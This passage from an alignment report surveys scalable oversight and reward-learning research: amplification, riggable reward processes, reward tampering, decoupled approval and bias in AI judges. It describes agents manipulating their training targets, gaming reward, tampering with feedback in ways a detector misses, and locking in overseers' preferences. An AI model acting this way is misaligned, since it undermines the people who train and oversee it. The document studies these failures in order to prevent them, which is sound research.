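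Hubinger mentions a way to recover HCH while still using approval, which is for the human to score X's answer by how close it is to what the human would have done before seeing it. Suppose a specialist reads the subanswers and gives "wait" a 60% chance of being right, and only then sees X's overall answer. X scores best by also saying 60%, and attaching a persuasive argument to its answer doesn't raise its score. The subanswers could still have influenced the specialist's 60%.

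Imitation isn't entirely safe either if X considers how its answers affect later training. Hubinger suggests that such a model might simplify its help, making it less useful, because the human would then be easier to predict. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't directly reward this. Hubinger proposes checking that the model is *myopic*, meaning that it chooses each answer by a fixed standard and not by the answer's consequences.

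Errors can also compound, even if every copy is trying to help. In the shuffling task, the combined system was always slightly less accurate at one level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because each right conclusion required several right subanswers. Suppose each copy gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and H combines ten subanswers, any one of which can spoil the conclusion. H's conclusions are then bad 9.6% of the time. If X learns to match that accuracy, and H combines ten of X's answers at the next level, 63% of H's conclusions there are bad.

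Christiano's response is *reliability amplification*, in which several copies of the AI discuss a question and vote on one another's proposals. In a simple version, three copies each fail independently 1% of the time and the majority decides. The majority fails about 0.03% of the time, so a conclusion that needs ten such subanswers fails about 0.3% of the time. Alternating between voting and combining subanswers in this version lowers the failure rate over time if it starts below about 3.5%.

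Voting makes errors more likely on questions that the copies usually get wrong. If each copy fails 60% of the time, a majority of three fails 65% of the time. Copies of one model are also likely to fail on the same questions, so assuming that they fail independently is optimistic. Christiano also acknowledges that a question may have many good answers, and that the well-behaved copies have to be able to recognise one another's. He adds that they must be roughly as capable as a badly behaved copy, or it could win them over.

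Some inputs might make nearly every copy fail, such as an argument that convinces people although it shouldn't. Christiano uses the term *security amplification* for making such inputs harder to find. He proposed splitting an argument up so that no copy has to consider all of it. One copy might judge only whether a conclusion follows from two premises, and another might judge how one of those premises was established. An attacker would then need an argument that was still convincing after the copies had split it up. Christiano thought such arguments might exist, but was not sure they should count as misleading. He later concluded that this way of splitting up the work could not succeed on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

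Critics argue that combining careful parts may not make a safe system, since many honest people, each performing one small step, could together carry out a harmful plan that none of them understands. Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good result, but argued that systems go wrong because something in them optimises for an unwanted outcome. The aim is therefore to start with weak agents that do not optimise for such outcomes, and to combine them in ways that do not introduce such optimisation. He thought the dispute was largely about whether people can divide intellectual work into small pieces, and hoped to settle it by experiment. The 2018 experiments could not settle it because they used tasks that already had a known way of being divided.

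*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that don't split easily into subtasks and that no single expert can check in full. Experts in different fields supply *complementary labels*, which mark a particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one. For example, a cardiologist might rule out one of several drugs without knowing which of the others is best. No expert has to combine subanswers from the model, which removes one way the model could influence the result.

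Theorists are also studying how much error a recursive method can tolerate. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues with finding conditions under which a form of debate that repeatedly splits questions into smaller ones remains sound. Their proofs rely on stability, which roughly means that small errors in the subanswers do not overturn the conclusion. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in its list of open problems that most practical computations will contain at least one unstable point. The specialists' 60 to 40 split is close to such a point, since a small change in one subanswer could reverse the verdict.

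*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how often a related form of bootstrapping would succeed. A trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The estimates come from games between models whose strengths are measured in Elo points, as in chess. At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower for stronger systems. In these games the stronger model works against its overseer. Amplification is meant to avoid creating such an opponent, and the figures suggest that oversight would often fail if it did not.

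## When is a training target outside the model's control?

In iterated amplification by imitation, the copies gain nothing by swaying the human. A more general safeguard would be a training target that the model cannot change. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out what that requires for agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Such an agent can earn more reward by acting well, but also by making sure that it learns an easy goal. An assistant rewarded for agreeing with the panel it advises is in the same position.

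### Two definitions

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. Its actions and the observations that follow form a *history*, h. The agent does not know which of several possible worlds, μ, it is in, so it assigns each world a probability and updates the probabilities as the history grows. A *reward function*, R, scores complete histories. Given a complete history, a *reward-learning process* assigns each reward function a probability of being the right one, P(R | h). In the example of the five specialists, the history contains the assistant's help and the panel's verdict, and a "treat" verdict selects the reward function that favours "treat".

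The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the world:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent infers from its history which world it is probably in, and the actual world determines the reward function. The agent can act to learn what this target is, but its actions cannot change the target.

A weaker condition is that the agent cannot shift the target on average. The process is *unriggable* if, whatever partial history h′ has come before,

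E[R | h′, π] is the same for every policy π.

The expected reward function is a weighted average of reward functions, for example half of one and half of another. If some policy shifts this average, the process is *riggable*. An uninfluenceable process is unriggable because learning from it is like looking up a fact, and nobody can expect looking up a fact to move their belief in a particular direction. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

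### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer determines the choice. Banking is the easier aim to satisfy, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 for medicine. The same learning process can pass or fail each test, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

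| What the child believes | What the choice of parent changes | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | The answer, whenever the parents disagree, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The answer, in a way the child can foresee | Riggable |

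In the middle case, the answer is banking half the time, whichever parent the child asks. The process is still influenceable, as the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" shows. In that world, a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right aim, while a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. Each would have to be the right aim in the same world, but no single fact about the world can give both results.

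Choosing what the panel sees is the assistant's equivalent of choosing a parent. Suppose it can summarise the trials in terms of either survival or quality of life. How the specialists would respond to each summary is a fact about them. If they would reach the same verdict from both, the assistant's choice doesn't affect it. But if the survival summary would lead to "treat" and the quality-of-life summary to "wait", and the assistant can foresee this, it chooses the verdict by choosing the summary.

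Each summary might also lead to "treat" for half the patients, but not the same half. A developer who monitored only the overall share of "treat" verdicts would see 50% with either summary and find no influence. If the assistant then learnt to predict from a patient's records which verdict each summary would lead to, the process would become riggable, because the definition applies after every partial history, including one that contains those records.

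An unriggable process can still let an agent reverse its target. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to earn the reward if its opponent wins instead. Either way, the reward is for a white win half the time, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and then plays to lose.

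### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example on a grid of 12 squares. Money is directly north of the agent's starting square, and a stethoscope is directly south. The father is one square west of the start, and the mother is two squares east. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. Each move reduces its reward by 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, its target remains an even mix of the two careers.

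The researchers compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, whose target is the answer a fixed default policy would have produced. The default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer was the target whether or not the agent asked her. The researchers also treated her answer as correct when they scored both agents.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its value by its own target | Its value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
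|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asks the mother even though it already knows her answer, because banking becomes its full target only after she has said so. An assistant might similarly refer a case to a panel just to have the specialists confirm a verdict it could already predict. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking, because the answer would replace its evenly mixed target with a less rewarding one. An assistant might likewise avoid consulting specialists who would set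 a standard that is hard to meet. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the agent asks the father because he is nearer, and pursues the wrong career whenever the mother would have disagreed.

Neither parent lies in these experiments, and the agent never argues with them. It affects the target only by choosing whom to ask and whether to ask at all. We can infer little from such small environments about how often a language model would behave this way, but the experiments show that an agent can manipulate its target even if every answer is sincere.

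### What rigging can cost

An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss that none of its possible aims could justify. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better for either career, with a reward of 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*.

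They proved that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows the best policy for that process. They also proved that one can replace the reward functions in any riggable process, without changing its structure, so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process may therefore look harmless with one set of rewards and become wasteful with another.

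A further theorem shows that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions. The counterpart can be rather artificial. In the middle version of the career example, it gives the world where both parents say "banker" a reward function of 1.5 times banking minus 0.5 times medicine, and the worlds where they disagree an even mix of the two. After the mother says "banker", the average over the remaining worlds is still exactly banking. Since the expected rewards are the same, so is the best behaviour, and switching to the uninfluenceable counterpart would not stop the chess agent from playing to lose.

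### The verdict that would have been given

The counterfactual agent's method can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If developers tell a new agent to pursue the aim somebody put in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't change the target. If the aim is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the aim is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't change it, because putting its own note in the envelope wouldn't change what somebody else would have written.

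In mathematical terms, the method picks a default policy π₀ and asks what the process would have concluded under it in each world:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

For the five specialists, the target would be the verdict they would have reached without the assistant. In the running example, that verdict is "wait" 68% of the time, and slanted help does not change this figure.

A target made of unassisted verdicts also loses the benefit of good help. A model that learnt to predict the verdicts of unassisted radiologists, for example, would learn the mistakes that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped other radiologists avoid.

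A developer could instead aim at the verdict that the panel would have reached with some other helper, such as a search engine, an unrelated model or a frozen earlier version of the assistant. The model in training can't change that target either, but the developer has to justify the helper's influence on the verdict. If the frozen version slants its help towards "treat", the counterfactual verdict may be "wait" only 32% of the time. The model can no more influence this target than the one with 68%. The criterion rules out targets that the model can influence, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining targets is right.

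The gridworld has the same gap. The standard agent's true value of 2.45 depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. If they had chosen the father's, asking him and following his answer would have been worth 5.2, while asking the mother and following hers would have been worth only 2.25.

The condition "had nobody switched the agent on" must also specify the time from which the agent is off. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people's own first judgements shifted while they worked with a biased network. Specialists who judge today's case alone may likewise still be influenced by the assistant's advice on last month's cases, and so give a different verdict from the one they would have given if they had never used it.

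Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. An agent that can influence those people can influence the modification. Designers who want an uninfluenceable target therefore have to make many decisions in advance, including what counts as "asking a parent". Having to decide in advance conflicts with the usual practice of correcting a panel's instructions when the first verdicts reveal a mistake.

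### Tracing the paths of influence

Diagrams can help developers find unwanted influence before training. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws arrows from causes to effects and marks which points are the agent's decisions and which are its rewards. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from a decision, through that thing, to a reward, though such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists. When experts reach verdicts with the assistant's help, a path runs from that help to the verdict to the reward. If the reward depends on a counterfactual verdict instead, the help still affects the panel's actual verdict, but that verdict no longer affects the reward, so the assistant has no incentive to control it.

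*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to compare ways of protecting a reward function. In its main example, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change the reward settings itself. An ordinary agent's best policy is to make both objects rewarding and collect both. A counterfactual agent that has learnt how the user makes corrections works out what the user would have chosen and collects diamonds.

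An alternative, *direct learning*, treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. This could keep the benefit of AI help, because an assisted verdict would count as stronger or weaker evidence depending on the help the expert received. However, designers must specify how the feedback relates to the intended reward function, because the agent never observes that function and so cannot learn the relationship from data.

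Slanted help can rig the training target if the learner doesn't account for how help affects verdicts. Suppose "treat" and "wait" are equally likely to be right, and an unassisted panel reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. With help slanted toward "treat", the panel chooses "treat" in 95% of cases where "treat" is right and 76% of cases where "wait" is right. After a "treat" verdict, a learner that uses these rates assigns "treat" a 56% chance of being right, and its average estimate across all verdicts stays at 50%. A learner whose designers assumed that help has no effect assigns "treat" an 80% chance after the same verdict. Slanted help raises this learner's average estimate from 50% to 71%, which makes the target riggable.

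The counterfactual method avoids this problem if people respond to the default policy in a stable way that the agent can learn. But Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a genuine correction that nobody would have made under the default. For example, if the assistant draws the specialists' attention to a decisive trial they didn't know about, their change of mind has no effect on the target. Both methods also leave the agent with a reason to seek information. This is usually desirable, but it might lead the agent to interrogate people against their will.

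They also propose a partial answer to the problem of modification. An agent can plan as if its present learning process will never change, then adopt the new one when people replace it. This gives it no reason to invite or resist the replacement. The approach works only under certain assumptions, including that the learning process affects the world only through the agent's actions. A published panel protocol would break that assumption if doctors elsewhere began to follow it.

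### No incentive does not mean no influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise these ideas. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. They then score an action a by

U(a, Z₀),

where Z₀ is how the delicate part would have developed under a default policy. The agent gets credit for its other effects but none for changing Z. Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual target is a special case, in which the delicate part is the process that settles the reward. Decoupled approval, which rewards an action other than the one the agent took, is another.

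In the simplest test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the new objective takes the long way round, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, since it isn't trying to keep the person in place even though it gains nothing by moving them.

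For a panel, the specialists' opinions would be the delicate part. An assistant might be rewarded for saving them time but not for the verdict they reach. The default verdict would be hard to measure, because the same specialists can't judge a case for the first time both with and without its help. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone cannot identify these effects over more than one step, although simulations can.

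Even a perfect version would remove only the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues say that safety also requires the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning unlikely to be harmed by unintended side effects. They tested this in a simulated news recommender where readers become more interested in whatever they see. The new objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in readers' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. In the terms used for the panel, the method removes learned influence but not leakage. The over-reliance experiments suggest that panels aren't stable either, since judges adopted wrong answers from models that nobody had trained to persuade them.

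Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore count side effects as influence too. They compared eight objectives for an AI whose users' preferences change over time. One objective judges each action by the preferences the person would have had without the AI, much as a counterfactual verdict does. This objective gives up any improvement the AI might have made to those preferences. It can also lead to influence, as the example of Derek shows. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one if he tried it. Without the AI, he would never take up poetry and would keep his ambition. An AI that serves this ambition therefore pushes him into a life that he then rejects.

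Every objective they compared either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. They also concede that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence instead of banning it. The method measures how far a person's expected preferences under the AI differ from those under a baseline policy, adds up the differences over time and caps the total. A suitable baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of development, so someone still has to choose and defend it.

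### Training in separate stages

All these analyses concern agents that act before their target is fixed. In much RLHF, by contrast, developers freeze the reward model before they train the language model. During that training run, the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes but can't change it. The reward model already includes any leanings that the panel picked up from an earlier assistant.

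The model regains control of its target if a live panel judges the cases it is advising on and its help is rewarded based on the result. Repeating the stages can also restore control. If the model from one stage advises the panel that supplies the next stage's verdicts, each target stays fixed during its own training run, but the model influences the next target. Ordinary training within a stage doesn't reward the model for that influence, but selecting models between stages can. Krueger and colleagues found this when they repeatedly copied the best-performing models. The models exploited their influence on future data more often when the researchers compared more of them at once or selected more frequently.

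Krueger and colleagues tried moving each model to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefits of its influence would go to another model. This largely worked in their simplest tests but not in the simulated news recommender. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it in a version of that recommender, it slowed the drift in readers' interests at first but led to more drift in the end.

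Fresh verdicts may not undo the influence of earlier stages either. Carroll and colleagues describe *reward lock-in*, in which an AI trained on a person's initial preferences acts to keep those preferences unchanged. Retraining may not help, because the person may express the same preferences again. If an assistant that learnt to favour "treat" keeps the specialists favouring it too, they will choose "treat" again in a new round of labelling, and the developers will have no sign that the specialists might otherwise have changed their minds.

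## Which ways of separating the assistant from the verdict work?

The assistant couldn't influence a training target based on what the specialists would have decided without it, but nobody can observe that counterfactual verdict. In practice, developers can collect the verdict before a proposal takes effect, ask the specialists about something other than the help they received, use a different model as the assistant, or have the specialists reach some verdicts without help. Each option removes one connection in the loop but leaves others.

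### Judging a proposal before it takes effect

Suppose an AI system proposes a new treatment protocol for a hospital. In *foresight evaluation*, specialists study the protocol's predicted effects and decide whether to adopt it. In *hindsight evaluation*, the hospital adopts it, and a year later the doctors who have used it judge how good it was. Those doctors have the advantage of having seen the results, but a year of using the protocol may also have changed their idea of a good result.

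Foresight evaluation scores a proposal a as V₀(f(a)), where f(a) is the proposal's results and V₀ is the judges' present standards. Hindsight evaluation scores it as V_a(f(a)), where V_a is the standards the judges would hold after living with the proposal. A system rewarded in hindsight can raise its score by improving the results or by changing V_a. Foresight removes the second option because the judges decide before the proposal's effects can change their standards. Developers can still learn from experience by using past results to train the model that predicts f(a).

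Even when specialists vote before a protocol is adopted, their verdict can depend on hindsight. Suppose protocol A gives patients six more months of life, and the doctors who use it will rate it 7 out of 10. Protocol B gives two more months but comes with software that constantly praises it, and the doctors who use it will rate it 9. Specialists who compare survival choose A. But if the predicted future is full of unfamiliar drugs and measures, they may stop comparing survival and rely on the ratings of the doctors who live in it. They then choose B, and the score is again V_a(f(a)), with each protocol rated by its own future users.

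The same thing happens if the prediction model shows the panel only the reports that future doctors will write. Showing predicted survival times and scans instead would leave more of the judgement to the present panel. But the less familiar the future is, the less specialists can understand such raw data without AI help, and that help can also influence the foresight verdict.

Foresight has a more immediate limit when a panel uses an assistant, because the specialists still see the assistant's argument for a proposal before they vote. Foresight only prevents the assistant from influencing them through the proposal's consequences.

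### Asking about an action that nobody took

Feedback is *decoupled* if it comes from someone whom the judged answer or outcome has not affected. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned this idea into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives feedback on that action. If the action interferes with the feedback, the agent gets the credit. Decoupled approval separates the action from the question put to the supervisor:

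1. The agent observes its situation, s.
2. It draws an action, a, from its policy π. It then makes a second, independent draw from the same policy to get a query, k.
3. It carries out a and asks the supervisor how good k would have been.
4. It receives the supervisor's approval of k, which a may have corrupted.
5. Training makes k more or less likely, according to that approval.

Suppose the true approval is δ(k) and the action adds an error c to whatever number the supervisor gives. The average update to the policy is then

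E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The two expectations in the last term separate because the agent drew a and k independently. The final factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all possible queries must add up to one. Tampering therefore adds noise but doesn't push the policy in any direction. If a and k were the same action, c would be larger for tampering actions, and training would reinforce them.

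Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between paired blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by moving a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
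|---|---|---|
| Rewards it could tamper with | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same rewards, with a penalty when a detector noticed tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. The agent maximised approval one step at a time, so it had no reason to seek later chances to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which let it tamper unnoticed in 46% of episodes.

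The proof assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate and that tampering shifts the feedback on every query by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think the second assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback on queries about themselves.

An assistant's suggestion is often an action of this kind. Return to the specialists who adopt "treat" more readily than "wait". They choose "treat" in 76% of cases after seeing "treat" and in 28% after seeing "wait", so ordinary approval always favours "treat", by 0.76 to 0.72. Under decoupled approval, the specialists see one suggestion and judge another, drawn independently. If the assistant suggests "treat" with probability p, the average approval of each answer is

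- "treat": 0.28 + 0.48p
- "wait": 0.72 − 0.48p

Training now favours "treat" only if p is above about 46%. An assistant that starts below that moves towards "wait", which most specialists would choose without its help. One that starts above it still moves towards "treat", reinforcing its own advice. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the method may allow self-aggrandizing actions as long as the agent rarely chooses them.

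Developers could avoid this circularity by giving the specialists AI help with one patient and asking for their verdict on another, but the panel would then reach that verdict without the benefit of the help.

Decoupling also makes the supervisor's work harder, because the supervisor has to imagine what an untaken action would have led to. Uesato and colleagues used a trained network as the supervisor, and their agents took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could judge. They mention amplification as a way to get better approval from people, but that would make the model being trained the assistant again.

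### Judges from another possible future

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, apply the same separation to judgements about the distant future. Their report, from the Alignment Research Center, is mainly about training an AI system to report facts that it knows and people can't check. An appendix assumes that this works and asks how the system should then choose its actions. A person today can't judge what the world should look like in a century, but may be able to judge who should decide tomorrow. The proposal therefore passes authority along a chain:

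1. The AI predicts many possible futures. Each contains people who could take over the decision, usually later versions of the present person.
2. The present person asks factual questions about these candidates, such as whether they have eaten and are unhurt, and picks a favourite.
3. The AI predicts whom that delegate would pick next, then whom the next delegate would pick, and so on for a long time.
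4. The AI chooses its present action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

The result is a predicted verdict by people who may never exist. The people who evaluate a future must not be the people living in it, so that the AI can't earn a good score by making its judges easy to please. If an assistant talks the specialists of one future into favouring "treat", specialists from another future question the AI about that development and decide whether it was good.

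Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions that this proposal needs:

- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for humans to work out what is good. Until then, the systems do only the basics, and these must be compatible with gaining resources and keeping people safe.
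- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and reason correctly about their situation.

A chain can also fail through small mistakes. If each daily choice of delegate has a 0.1% chance of going permanently wrong, the chain has a 69% chance of still being sound after a year and less than a 3% chance after ten. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. The comparison is fair for ordinary mistakes but less reassuring about deliberate influence, since a check on food and injuries would not detect an advertisement that slowly changes someone's values.

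They also admit that the AI may be unable to answer questions about what people would say in futures that won't happen, and that the judges may have different preferences from everyone in the future they judge. Using judges from elsewhere helps only if they have escaped the influence in question. If the same assistant advises specialists in every future and leads them all towards "treat", exchanging judges won't remove its influence.

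Everything also depends on the AI answering honestly, a problem the rest of the report leaves open. Suppose developers train a *reporter*, the part of the system that answers questions, on cases where people know what happened. It could learn to translate the system's knowledge into human terms, or to predict what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. Both kinds of reporter get perfect scores if people label every training case correctly, but if people make even one mistake, the reporter that predicts their conclusions fits the data better. Judges who relied on that reporter would get back the conclusions they would probably have reached themselves.

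### Using a different model as the assistant

A simpler precaution is to stop the trained model from advising the panel. Developers can use a frozen earlier version as the assistant, or a model from another company. Either way, the rewards used in training no longer change the assistant's advice. The more preferences and mistakes the two models share, the less independence this provides. The best evidence on this comes from AI judges, which score other models' answers directly.

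In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, compare answers written by each family. No model judged its own text. Qwen wrote the best answers, so a Qwen judge could prefer them without bias. The researchers therefore measured whether judges from each family supported that family's answers more than other judges did. Yi's answers, for example, won 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% on average from the others. All four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 8.4 for Gemma and 6.7 on average.

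Better answers don't seem to explain this, since the effect was just as strong after controlling for human judgements of quality. Familiarity explains much of it. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each token, or piece of text, in answers from their own family, and controlling for this shrank the effect by 61%. A larger flaw was that 55.4% of the judges' comparisons came out differently when the two answers swapped places.

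Other studies suggest that favouritism varies between model families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effects were small, and a Qwen judge supported its own family 2.78 points less than other judges did. The closest evidence on frozen predecessors comes from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), in which LLaVA-1.5, an older model that handles images and text, tended to favour its successors.

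Models can also become related through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small "student" models on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students. Their score is the percentage by which a judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of two judges' ratings of that student. For example, if a student gets a 60% win rate from its own teacher and 40% from the other judge, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one base model and 27.9% with another. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero.

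The bias was larger when the judge was more closely related to the model that wrote the training data. It was 19.3% when one had inherited from the other and both had used the same instructions, 8.9% for models from the same series, and 2.8% for models from different series of the same family. A frozen earlier version is usually a close relative by this standard. A model from another company may also be one if either company trained its model on the other's output.

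Verdicts can carry favouritism as well. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small judge models on verdicts and written feedback from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They tested the judges on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer. The judge trained on GPT-4's output picked the better answer in 18.2% of pairs, and the one trained on GPT-3.5's output did so in 26.9%. When the researchers kept only training cases where both teachers had reached the same verdict, the gap narrowed to 18.0% against 23.0%, so the written feedback must have carried some of the bias. A model that learns to forecast a panel's verdicts could pick up an assistant's leanings in the same way if it also trains on explanations that the assistant helped to write.

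Models with no known family tie can still favour each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that all nine AI judges in its tests gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

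Developers could measure this similarity before they choose an assistant. For questions with two options, one measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen by chance. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between independence and identical errors. The same research found that strong models gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike, so a dissimilar assistant may also teach more.

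These studies measured AI judges, and a human panel would pass on only part of its assistant's favouritism. If specialists followed an assistant's preference half the time, a bias of 6.7 points would shift their choices by about 3.4 points. That shift is small for one verdict, but it is always in the same direction, so collecting more verdicts won't average it out.

Independence can also be lost over time. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz describes how this happens in search engine research. Researchers check an AI judge against human assessors and find that the two agree. Developers then build similar judges into their search systems, which makes the systems better by human standards too. But the new systems now produce results that fit the judge's criteria, and the earlier check did not cover any systems like that. Dietz compares this to letting a search algorithm's own top 20 results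 define which documents are relevant, which would give the algorithm a perfect score.

Dietz concludes that every cycle needs fresh human judgements, because developers can build an AI judge into a system but not human judgement. An AI-assisted panel weakens this safeguard, because developers can also build in the assistant that guides the panel.

A third option is to stop basing the assistant's reward on the verdict, for example by rewarding a critic only for finding errors that developers planted. This removes learned influence but not leakage. Developers also need a way to measure good help without relying on the panel, and planted errors may not resemble the ones that matter.

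### Keeping some verdicts free of help

The most direct way to separate the two is to record specialists' judgments before they see anything from the assistant. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* explains why the order matters. Many companies have an AI judge score an answer and then ask a person to correct the score. People tend to anchor on the score and approve it, especially when they are busy. If developers then use the "corrected" scores as examples for the judge, it learns from its own opinions, now labeled as human judgments.

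Asking people to grade first prevents this anchoring, but it leaves them without support on a hard task. They miss relevant information, interpret the criteria differently from one another, and revise their criteria as they go, partly in response to the answers they happen to see. The article proposes instead that experts list the information a good answer must contain, and that a language model then look for each item in the answers. The experts thus contribute their knowledge before any model has influenced their view of an answer, though the model can still make mistakes when matching answers to the list.

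Developers can use unassisted verdicts as training data or as a check on the assisted ones. Even a small share of unassisted verdicts in the training data can have a large effect. In the imitation model of the five specialists, the gap is multiplied by a in each round. If a fraction u of the judgements is unassisted, the gap is multiplied by a(1 − u) instead. At a = 0.99, making one judgement in ten unassisted cuts the time to halve the gap from 69 rounds to six.

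Keeping the same tenth of verdicts unassisted has almost no effect under majority-seeking, where the model always gives the answer that won most often. At a = 0.5, 84% of assisted panels choose "treat" when the assistant always suggests it, compared with 32% of unassisted panels. "Treat" therefore remains the majority verdict until about 65% of all verdicts are unassisted. Developers who use a few unassisted verdicts to offset the assistant's influence would need to weight them far above their share of the total, or train on them separately.

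As a check, unassisted verdicts show how far the assistant moves the panel, provided that chance decides which cases get help. Otherwise, the panel might use the assistant mostly on hard cases, and the difference between the cases would look like an effect of the help. Suppose unassisted panels choose "treat" 50% of the time, and developers want to detect a shift to 60%. By the usual standards, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when help has no effect, and should detect a real shift of this size 80% of the time. The number of verdicts in each group is then roughly

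n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384.

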